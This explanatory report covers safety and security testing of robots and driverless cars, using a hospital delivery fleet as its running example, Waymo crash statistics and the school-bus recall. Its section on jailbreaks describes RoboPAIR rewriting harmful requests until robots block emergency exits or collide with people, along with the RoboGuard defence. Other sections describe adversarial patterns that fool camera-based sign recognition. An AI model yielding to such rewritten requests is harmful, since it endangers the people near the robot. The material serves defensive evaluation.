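The models' layouts did expose real faults in the robot's navigation, leading to more collisions and fewer completed tasks than the random layouts. The lowest-scoring layout had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point. In 50 runs of it, the robot had 89 collisions and ran out of time 15 times. A similar layout produced 144 collisions. The robot could not recognise that it was boxed in, so it either kept trying until time ran out or pushed aside an obstacle, which in a hospital could be a drip stand.

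Other layouts only sounded dangerous. The robot completed one without a collision, although the model's description had the obstacles "placed in strategic positions to block the most direct routes". A convincing description is therefore not evidence of a fault until someone has tested the layout.

The language models' advantage over the random generators may be smaller than it looks. The models usually used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, while the random generators often used fewer. A crowded room is harder to cross whatever its layout, so a random generator that always used the maximum would have been a fairer comparison. The models also sometimes exceeded the limit of 10 obstacles, and a failure in such a layout may fall outside the conditions the robot was meant to handle.

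Hodge and colleagues did not test a physical robot, use moving obstacles or retrain the robot to see whether the faults disappeared. They found that the models covered less of the room than random generation did, and they recommend using both. The hospital could use such a system to suggest test layouts with little effort, if someone who knows the corridors removes the layouts that could never occur there.

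### Robots that can recognise a danger

Developers cannot stage every task that a robot run by a general-purpose model might be given, so they also test the model's general ability to recognize danger. Google DeepMind has built a series of such tests, called ASIMOV.

In the first version, from March 2025, models judged whether situations in pictures and short texts were safe. The score was the share of answers that matched human judgements (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). Google DeepMind trained its robot-reasoning models on such questions, so a good score could partly reflect training on the format.

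Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues introduced the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). They drew on real hospital injury reports and on rules about what a robot can safely do, and used AI to turn some of the scenes into images and videos. The dangers are common-sense ones, such as a box too heavy to lift or a cup of hot coffee handed to a child. In one type of question, the model reads a description and picks the most likely injury.

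The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with a system that uses two models. A reasoning model plans the task and sends instructions to an action model, which turns them and camera images into movement. According to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests from the action model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is unsure. This is closer to real work than a quiz about injuries, because the model has to decide what the robot does next.

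Parada's announcement contains no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic. In its model card for the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to a separate safety report for these tests and reports "significant gains" in following safety instructions and monitoring people nearby. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, add that the model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models on both. They also found that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and let it resume only once the area was clear. They do not give the number of trials or the distance at which the robot stopped, and a hospital would need to know both. Google DeepMind developed the benchmark as well as the model, so an outside laboratory's results would be more persuasive.

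### From recognising a danger to avoiding it

A robot can recognise a danger and still hit someone. If it moves at speed v, takes time t to react and then slows at a constant rate a, it travels

v × t + v² / (2a)

before it stops. At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the distance is 1 metre. If the model needs a full second, the distance becomes 1.5 metres. A patient who steps out 1.2 metres ahead is safe in one case and not in the other, although the robot recognised the danger both times.

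Limiting the speed to 2 km/h at the blind corner reduces the distance to about 0.7 metres, even with the slower reaction. In this example, the speed limit protects the patient better than halving the reaction time would.

A one-second delay is a realistic concern. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 was off by an average of 0.96 seconds in a test of finding the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. The test did not involve people stepping in front of a robot, but it shows that a model's timing can be far less accurate than a moving machine requires.

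*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses separate low-level systems alongside the reasoning model for tasks such as avoiding collisions. Testers have to examine these systems too, since a correct decision to stop is little help if the command reaches the motors late. They also have to test the model's judgement, since a good collision sensor would not prevent a robot from handing hot coffee to a child.

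Researchers have begun to test what robots do during a task as well as how models answer questions. According to *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), early tests of this kind mostly checked whether a robot would refuse a dangerous instruction. In IS-Bench, a newer test, the instruction is harmless and the danger appears during the task. A similar case in a hospital would be a robot that is taking a meal tray to bed 12 when a visitor puts a bag down in its path. Refusing the order or stopping for good would not help, because the patient still needs the meal.

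Two benchmarks from November 2026 continue in this direction. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) presents household hazards in a "closed loop", in which each action changes what the model faces next. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) covers both understanding a risk and responding to it. Closed-loop tests can reveal when a robot identifies a hazard correctly but still drives into it. If the tests are simulated, someone still has to check the simulator against a real robot.

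### Right on average or right every time

Most of these tests produce an average, which can hide how consistent a system is. Suppose two robots each face ten arrangements of oxygen tubes, ten times each, and both succeed in 90 of the 100 runs. One misses a tube about once in every ten runs, whatever the arrangement. The other never fails in nine arrangements and always fails in the tenth, a clear tube on a sunlit floor. The hospital could prevent the second robot's failures by closing the blinds, but it would have no comparable remedy for the first robot's.

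*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in general-purpose models. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people can easily answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The stricter score was the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or give 16 correct answers in a row. On that score, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

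The researchers estimated this probability from the six tries. If a model gives c correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct is

c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3).

For five correct answers, this is 1/3. A model that makes one mistake in 24 answers within a family therefore scores 33% for that family, although its average there is about 96%.

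If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of being right all four times. Repeating a question therefore revealed almost nothing new, but changing it slightly revealed much more. For the weakest model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, these figures were 84% and 53%, so repetition alone was enough to show that it often answered the same question correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others.

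A reliability test for a robot should therefore include both repeats and variants. A supplier that shows the robot stopping 200 times for the same dummy in the same light has mostly tested repeats. If the robot behaves like GPT-6.2 Astra, the hospital would learn more from the next hundred runs if the team changed the gown, the walking aid and the lighting.

Different models also fail on the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few failures. Buying a second perception system from another company therefore does not guarantee that the two systems will fail independently.

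About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. Extra reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with text. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon lowered its consistency score by 42 percentage points in mathematics but by only three in vision. More reasoning time may therefore do little to improve a robot's visual perception.

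These scores measure how well models answer single questions about pictures, not how safely a robot would behave. The models did not have to move anything or react before someone reached them. Most of the pictures were AI-generated, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the error rates do not apply to everyday scenes. The scores also count a mistake about a sign's colour as much as a mistake about an object's location. A robot's bumper switch might make some errors harmless, and a correct answer could still come too late to prevent an injury.

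The hospital would have to apply the method to the robot itself. It could stage each hazard in four variants, run each variant four times, and count the hazard as passed only if the robot avoids contact in all 16 runs. Sixteen runs without contact would show with 95% confidence only that the robot fails less than about 17% of the time in that mix of variants. To support the 99% detection rate assumed for oxygen tubes in the safety case, the team would need about 300 contact-free runs with tubes alone.

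## Security assessment: threat analysis and attack tests

An attacker would seek out the spot where the robot's camera works worst, so the hospital can't assign attacks a rate per thousand hours as it can for accidental hazards such as an oxygen tube. A security assessment usually begins with a threat analysis, in which engineers list what someone could attack, how they could reach it, how hard the attack would be and what harm could follow. Specialists then attack the system, with the owner's permission, to test its protections.

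### A threat analysis for the hospital robot

A first version for the 20 robots might look like this, with invented ratings of difficulty:

| Target | Way in | Difficulty | Possible physical harm | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server that controls the fleet | Hospital network | Low, if ordinary office computers can reach it | Robots driven into people or halted in doorways | Separate network, firewall, individual logins |
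| Radio link to a robot | A device in the corridor or car park | Medium | A stop command that never arrives | Messages the robot can authenticate; a safe stop if the link fails |
| Camera images | A printed pattern on a wall or trolley | Unknown until tested | A missed patient or a needless emergency stop | Laser scanner, bumper switch |
| Spoken instructions | Anyone within earshot | Low | A blocked fire exit | Short list of permitted tasks, separate check on each plan |
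| Software updates | The maker's own computers | High | The same dangerous fault in every robot | Digital signatures, installation on two robots first |

The server needs the most attention because one successful attack on it reaches the whole fleet. Aethon's TUG robots had this weakness. Hundreds of hospitals used them to deliver medicines and supplies, according to Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022). Cynerio, a healthcare security firm, found five critical flaws that affected the robots. An intruder could have made them crash into staff and visitors, among other things (HIT Consultant, 2022). Cynerio's lead researcher said an attacker would have needed very little skill and no special privileges (Industrial Cyber, *Cynerio detects JekyllBot:5 vulnerabilities in Aethon TUG smart autonomous robots*).

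The robots used Wi-Fi to communicate with lifts, fire alarms and automatic doors, according to Security Affairs. SC Media reports that a researcher working at a customer's hospital noticed odd network traffic that seemed to come from the lift and door sensors. Braking tests would not have revealed the flaws, which this outsider found by chance after the robots were already at work.

Aethon issued several patches, one of which required new firmware and an operating system update. It also checked that firewalls were active at every site, according to *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the US health department (HHS). The alert advises hospitals to keep such control systems off the internet and separate from the business network, and passes on a reminder to analyse the impact of a defence before installing it. That analysis is sensible for a robot that depends on other equipment, since a badly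 configured firewall could cut it off from the fire alarm.

### Why nobody knows how likely an attack is

Cybersecurity is one of Waymo's twelve criteria. Favarò and colleagues write that staff assess each vulnerability for the possibility that an attack will succeed, based on how difficult the attack would be to develop and carry out. Staff also assess how severely an attack could affect the service, the public and the companies that run the service. They can place the two ratings on a grid, and any vulnerability that poses a substantial risk goes on to detailed analysis, repair or escalation.

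The grid can give a minor flaw and a serious one the same score. Suppose the hospital rates possibility and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. A flaw that lets any visitor cancel a linen delivery scores 3 × 1 = 3. A flaw that takes experts months to exploit but gives them control of all 20 robots scores 1 × 3 = 3. The hospital would do better to add a rule that any flaw giving an outsider control of the robots' movement goes to senior managers, whatever its score.

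Neither rating is the probability that someone will attempt an attack. Waymo's staff may evaluate that probability too, but only if they have information about who might want to attack. Engineers can count past failures of worn brakes, but to estimate how likely an attack is, they would have to predict what people want, and those people may change their minds when a flaw becomes public or a tool makes it easier to exploit. Suppose one in five attempts on the hospital's server would succeed. The hospital can expect one takeover every 500 years if attempts come once a century, but one every year if they come five times a year.

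McKeon, in *JekyllBot:5 Vulnerabilities Impact Mobile Robot Used in Healthcare*, writes that most attackers want money and have no incentive to harm patients or disrupt hospitals. The first claim is more convincing than the second, because a criminal who wants a ransom has a good reason to stop the medicine round. Control Engineering's *How to create a physical AI security, safety framework* names ransom as a motive for hijacking machines of this kind.

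Two standards give assessors a method that does not depend on predicting attempted attacks. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles from first design to the end of their life. Engineers rate the impact of each threat on safety, finances, operation and privacy. They then rate how feasible the attack is, for example by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. They use the resulting risk rating to decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk.

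IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, fits the hospital's robots better. It divides a system into zones with controlled connections between them. The robots' server, for example, might have its own zone, with one link to the lifts and another to the pharmacy. The series also defines four security levels, which range from protection against accidental or casual misuse to protection against determined specialists with extensive resources. By choosing a level, the hospital specifies what kind of attacker each zone should withstand.

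Both standards grew out of conventional engineering and offer little guidance on attacks such as a printed pattern that fools a camera. In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) propose a framework for AI that combines threat modelling, attack tests and audits into an overall level of confidence, but they have not yet validated it on real systems.

### Fooling the camera

Many laboratory studies have shown that a printed pattern can make an image-recognition model miss a road sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether this works on commercially sold cars. They drove four recent cars from leading brands at 5 mph towards stop signs and speed limit signs in an empty rooftop car park. They put patterns produced by three published methods on the signs. They had developed these patterns on publicly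 available image-recognition models, as an attacker without access to a car's software would have to. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display did not show the sign.

Of the 30 attacks tested, each a different combination of car, sign, method and public model, 28 had no effect. The other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested research models. Three runs are too few to rule out an attack, because one that works 63% of the time would fail all three about once in 20.

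Wang and colleagues suspect that memory explains part of the difference. Three of the four cars still had a sign in memory a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and cleared it only after passing the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every camera check, but a false sign has to be detected only once. If a pattern works in half of all checks and the car makes ten independent checks, the attacker has about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰) of hiding a sign and a 99.9% chance of getting a false one accepted.

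Memory cannot fully explain the results, because the two successful attacks were on a car that had it, while all six attempts on the car without it failed. However, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a later test in which false signs had a 97% success rate against two production cars, with ten drives per scenario on a sunny afternoon. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children when no real sign showed either.

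All of these results come from physical cars, but they concern what appeared on a display, and neither team measured whether a car drove through a junction or braked for no reason. For the hospital, the memory effect suggests that it may be hard to hide a real obstacle from a robot that remembers obstacles, but easy to stop the robot with a fake one, which is dangerous in the doorway of a resuscitation room. The hospital should also insist on tests of the complete robot, because results for the vision model alone can overstate or understate the risk. One of the two successful attacks had worked less than 20% of the time on research models.

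### Talking a robot into it

A robot that takes instructions through a language model can also be "jailbroken", which means that an attacker words a request so that the model ignores its safety training. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes RoboPAIR, a program that rewrites a harmful request until the model accepts it. RoboPAIR succeeded every time against a driving model to which the attackers had full access, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot to which they had partial access, and a four-legged Unitree Go2 whose inner workings they could not access. The attackers got robots to block emergency exits and deliberately collide with people.

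Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, tested a defence called RoboGuard. A second language model, which never sees the user's words, reads the robot's map of its surroundings and turns general rules such as "do not harm anyone" into precise limits for that place. Conventional software then checks the robot's plan against the limits and replaces any plan that breaks them. The researchers tried 70 harmful requests in each of three kinds of simulated environment, then 35 on a physical Jackal robot. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

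| Setting | Form of attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation | Request inside a ready-made template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Simulation | RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulation | RoboPAIR with full view of the guard | Not tested | 5.2% |
| Physical robot | Plain request | 0% | 0% |
| Physical robot | RoboPAIR | 100% | 0% |

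An untrained tester is of little use. Someone who made only plain requests for the robot to hit a person would have seen it refuse nearly every time and might have approved it.

The defence is impressive, especially since the robot still completed all its harmless tasks. But even with no successful attacks in 35 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 8% at 95% confidence, so the physical trial does not show that RoboGuard works better on real robots than in simulation. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the difference to harder scenarios in the simulation. Most failures there occurred because the second model left out a necessary limit, for instance one that required inferring that a hammer can be a weapon. The guard also relies on the robot's map, so it cannot account for a patient the camera misses.

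*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), another survey, points out that such attacks need a lot of computing power and considerable access to the target. That would rule out most hospital visitors, though perhaps not someone who practises on the same model elsewhere. An attacker may not need to speak to the robot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a benchmark in which misleading cues in the surroundings caused the dangerous behaviour 2.5 times as often as an earlier method based on voice commands.

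### Taking over the radio link

Studies of robot communications usually report a flaw and what it lets an attacker do, rather than a success rate. In an assessment summarised in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the company Alias Robotics and two independent researchers found that anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control of a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. Several Unitree models shared a built-in secret, so an attacker who had learned it from one robot could use it on others.

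An attack on such a flaw can spread to robots the attacker is not near. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites research in which an attack could pass from robot to robot over Bluetooth. It also warns that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step on the stairs. An attacker could therefore hurt someone beside a walking robot just by slowing its messages. The same delay would hardly matter to a wheeled robot that stops by itself when the link fails.

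### Patch today or test first

When researchers find a flaw like this, the security team wants to install a patch within days, but the safety team wants to know what else the patch changes. Fully repeating the hospital's statistical trial would take years, so the two teams have to compromise.

The pressure to patch grew sharply in 2026. By mid-November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that year (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November alone, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. AI has made flaws much easier to find. It also helps attackers work out what a newly released patch repairs, according to a Google report described in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Each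 day spent testing a patch after its release therefore gives attackers another day to exploit the flaw in unpatched robots.

Hurried patches can also cause problems. A security executive quoted in The Straits Times said that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. In November 2026 an internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to come back up after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation.

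That is the only outage that month that officials tied directly to security patching, although the NSA itself spoke of scheduled routine maintenance. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government found no sign that the failures were connected. But the other outages also support the safety team's concern, since several began with a change that someone had expected to be harmless.

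VulnCheck knew of real attacks using only 1,363 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities, or about 1.4%. This figure counts only attacks that somebody noticed, and it is an average over all kinds of software. It therefore doesn't justify ignoring a flaw that gives an attacker direct access to a robot's motors, or waiting for evidence of an attack before patching it.

### Deciding in advance what to retest

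Suppose 30 flaws a year affect the robot's software and a full safety review takes three weeks. Reviewing every patch separately would take 90 weeks of review a year. The hospital and the maker can avoid this by separating the safety functions from the software that needs frequent patches. If the bumper switch and the speed limiter run on their own hardware, and nothing on the network can change them, a patch to the server cannot disable them.

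The robot's stop command has to be separate in practice from the systems that security patches change. For example, a patch that encrypts the robot's messages might delay its main computer's responses by 0.2 seconds. If the stop command passes through that computer, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 centimetres further before it brakes, even though the braking software hasn't changed.

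The two organisations can also agree, before the first emergency, how much testing each kind of change needs. An invented agreement might read:

| Change | Tests before release to the fleet | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Repair to the server's login page | Start, stop and recall two robots | One day |
| New operating system on the robot | Timing of the stop command; staged runs at the blind corner; one day on two robots | One week |
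| New radio software | The same, plus loss of signal in the lifts | One week |
| Retrained vision model, or a higher speed limit | Full safety review | None set |

Someone has to check that the maker has put each patch in the right row, because a maker in a hurry will prefer the first row. If the flaw is too urgent to wait for testing, the hospital can disconnect the affected link, halve the robots' speed or send porters instead. These measures have drawbacks too. Control Engineering warns that cutting a robot's power may not leave it in a safe state, so staff should bring the fleet back to its charging bays before switching anything off.

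### What the EU now requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets duties for makers of hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It would cover a linen robot sold in the EU, but not medical devices or approved road vehicles, which have their own cybersecurity rules. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and its duties apply in two stages.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) predicts that the reports will increase pressure on companies to fix flaws, which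 will sharpen the conflict with safety testing.

Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that manufacturers must then assess security risks, test their products regularly and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Manufacturers must also review whether new threats call for new tests, so repeating the same test every year will not be enough.

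The Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 addresses part of the patching problem. An update counts as a "substantial modification" if it changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects its compliance with the essential requirements. The modified product then needs a new conformity assessment, but the manufacturer does not have to retest unaffected parts. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, says the final text makes it less likely that routine security fixes will bring disproportionate paperwork. A patch that falls outside this definition can still lengthen the robot's stopping distance, so the hospital also needs its own table.

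A hospital that buys a robot before 11 December 2027 gets less protection. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that products already on the market by then generally fall under the Act only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The reporting duty still applies to them, even after the maker has stopped supporting them. A hospital buying robots now should therefore write five years of security patches into the contract.

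### What a passed attack test supports

Suppose the hospital hires two experienced testers for ten days. They get a login to the hospital network but not the robot's source code, and they fail to take control of a robot. The hospital can conclude that this version resisted the attacks those two people tried, with that access, over those ten days. It cannot estimate a failure rate from this result, as it could from 300 runs past an oxygen tube, because the next attacker will not choose at random from the methods that failed.

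A criminal group can spend longer than ten days on an attack. The conclusion also becomes outdated quickly, because a new AI tool may give an amateur the skill of the specialists the hospital hired. If two specialists judged the robot secure in 2025, that is weak evidence that it can withstand attackers using the tools of late 2026, even if nobody has changed the robot.

The testers should report the software version, their experience, the access they had, the hours they spent and every attack they tried, including those they abandoned for lack of time. The hospital can then compare these attacks with its threat analysis. If nobody tried to reach the server through the lifts, for example, the hospital can use any extra day of testing to try that.

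## Deployed systems: crash records, recalls and investigations

Once a system is in service, people can compare its assessors' predictions with what happened. Driverless taxis have the largest public record. Waymo publishes crash data for the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

### Waymo's cars and human drivers

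The table compares three kinds of crash, each counted per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These rates imply that Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The intervals are calculated as if crashes were independent random events, and they exclude any error in the human rate.

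Waymo's analysts build the human-driver benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same areas. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. They then weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. People who do 20% of their driving downtown would average 2.8, but a taxi fleet that does 60% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.4.

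The analysts also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing the number of crashes by the total mileage of all vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Waymo researchers led the peer-reviewed papers behind this method. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first paper, which covered 7.1 million miles, found an 80% reduction in injury crashes. That figure has barely changed as the mileage has grown 38-fold. Outsiders can download the crash list and match it to federal records, but the mileage data comes from Waymo.

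The reduction varies a good deal by type of crash. These are the injury crashes:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
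| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersections account for nearly half of the injury crashes avoided. Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, but about 17% of those expected from human drivers. Their share can be higher without Waymo having more of them, if they fall by less than injury crashes overall. Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault, so many of the 88 crashes may involve a driver running into a Waymo from behind, but the published totals do not separate these.

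For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, Waymo had nine against an expected 13, too small a difference to rule out chance.

### Could the reporting explain the difference?

Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, and acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. Without this correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such correction, and the reductions are just as large, so underreporting explains little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

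An NHTSA order requires companies to report every driverless-car crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag deploys. Waymo considers it highly unlikely that any such crash is missing from its data. The regulator can investigate gaps in reporting only if it notices them.

Crash reports can mislead by leaving out facts, as those from Cruise, a rival taxi company owned by General Motors, did in 2023. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. A table of crashes would still have included this one, but it would not have shown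 that a manoeuvre meant to reduce the risk had made the injuries worse, which was the most important detail for an assessor.

Waymo's count of serious crashes may be too low, because the company classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Waymo's data through December 2025 imply three serious crashes, and so does the later edition, which covers six more months. Either the cars had no serious crashes in those six months, when human drivers would have had more than a dozen, or some reports had not arrived. If three more cases turned up, the reduction compared with human drivers would still be about 90%.

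### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims provide a partial check because they do not depend on police reports. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. They found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

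The insurance study's reductions were still 86% and 90% against vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. This answers the objection that the benchmark for the crash data includes many old cars.

Liability claims usually depend on who was responsible, so compared with crash counts, they reflect more of the mistakes Waymo's cars make and less of the cars' ability to avoid other people's mistakes. Swiss Re has reason to want accurate figures because insurers lose money when they misjudge risk. But Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so its data are more independent than the study itself.

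### Roads, drivers and deaths

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, because its freeway mileage is still small. Its good record there is therefore not evidence that the cars are safe on freeways.

The comparison also does not adjust for time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo does more of its driving then, the benchmark understates how often humans would crash driving the same hours. Weather may bias the comparison in Waymo's favor, because Waymo can pause a whole city's service in a flood, while some people still have to drive to work. None of the cities has much snow, so the record provides little evidence of how safely Waymo would drive in Minneapolis in January.

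The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo defends this as a comparison with the status quo, and nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes over the same distance, as a rough assumption, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would compare with 512, a reduction of 64%, which is smaller than the reduction against the full benchmark but still substantial.

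Some Waymo cars are empty, which must reduce injury crashes somewhat. But the cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and accepts that it has not driven far enough to report them separately. At the national rate for 2025, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so chance alone could easily produce one death or five. Quartz (2026) reports the same concern among analysts, who also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

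On 24 September 2026 Waymo said that its cars had prevented injuries to at least 841 people. That number is an estimate from the benchmark, and the company overstates the data by calling them "unequivocal". Still, a large reduction in injury crashes on these streets is the best explanation of the evidence, and none of the objections comes close to accounting for the whole reduction.

But the totals combine all versions of the software. Comparing the two editions suggests that the injury rate in the four older cities was about 0.59 per million miles in the first half of 2026, down from 0.71 in all earlier years. Someone who watched only these averages would have missed that an August 2025 software release made the cars drive past school buses.

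### The school bus violations

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off.

On 17 October NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, a first-stage inquiry, in response to a media report. The agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and concludes that similar earlier incidents were likely.

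The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its own buses. Its bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found the violations only because its buses carried cameras to catch drivers who ignore the stop arm. A city without bus cameras could have had as many violations without any record of them.

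Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to the 20 August release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software already had features to stop a car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The new predictions sometimes triggered these features while a Waymo was waiting for a school bus, so the software classified the car as being in the way and moved it on. The features had not caused this problem before the release.

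Waymo's staff noticed the first case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to install a fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it on the cars between 5 and 17 November.

### The district asks Waymo to stop

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that software updates were in place. The district then learned of more violations. Its 20 November letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's assurance. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

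The timing is less damning than it first appears, because the fix did not reach every car until 17 November and some of the five incidents may have involved cars with the old software. But a school official who read that the updates were in place could not have known this.

The district demanded that Waymo stop its service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, an NHTSA official asked whether Waymo had stopped or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

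Waymo refused to suspend the service but agreed to a recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed to the low rate of pedestrian injuries but said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had already updated all of them, so none came off the road.

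There is a safety argument for Waymo's refusal. The disputed hours make up about 24% of a week. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove roughly 400,000 miles a week in Austin, where its injury-crash rate was 2.73 per million miles below the benchmark. If human drivers had made Waymo's journeys during those hours, there would have been about one more injury crash every four weeks. Waymo drove less in 2025, so the number of extra crashes would have been lower then.

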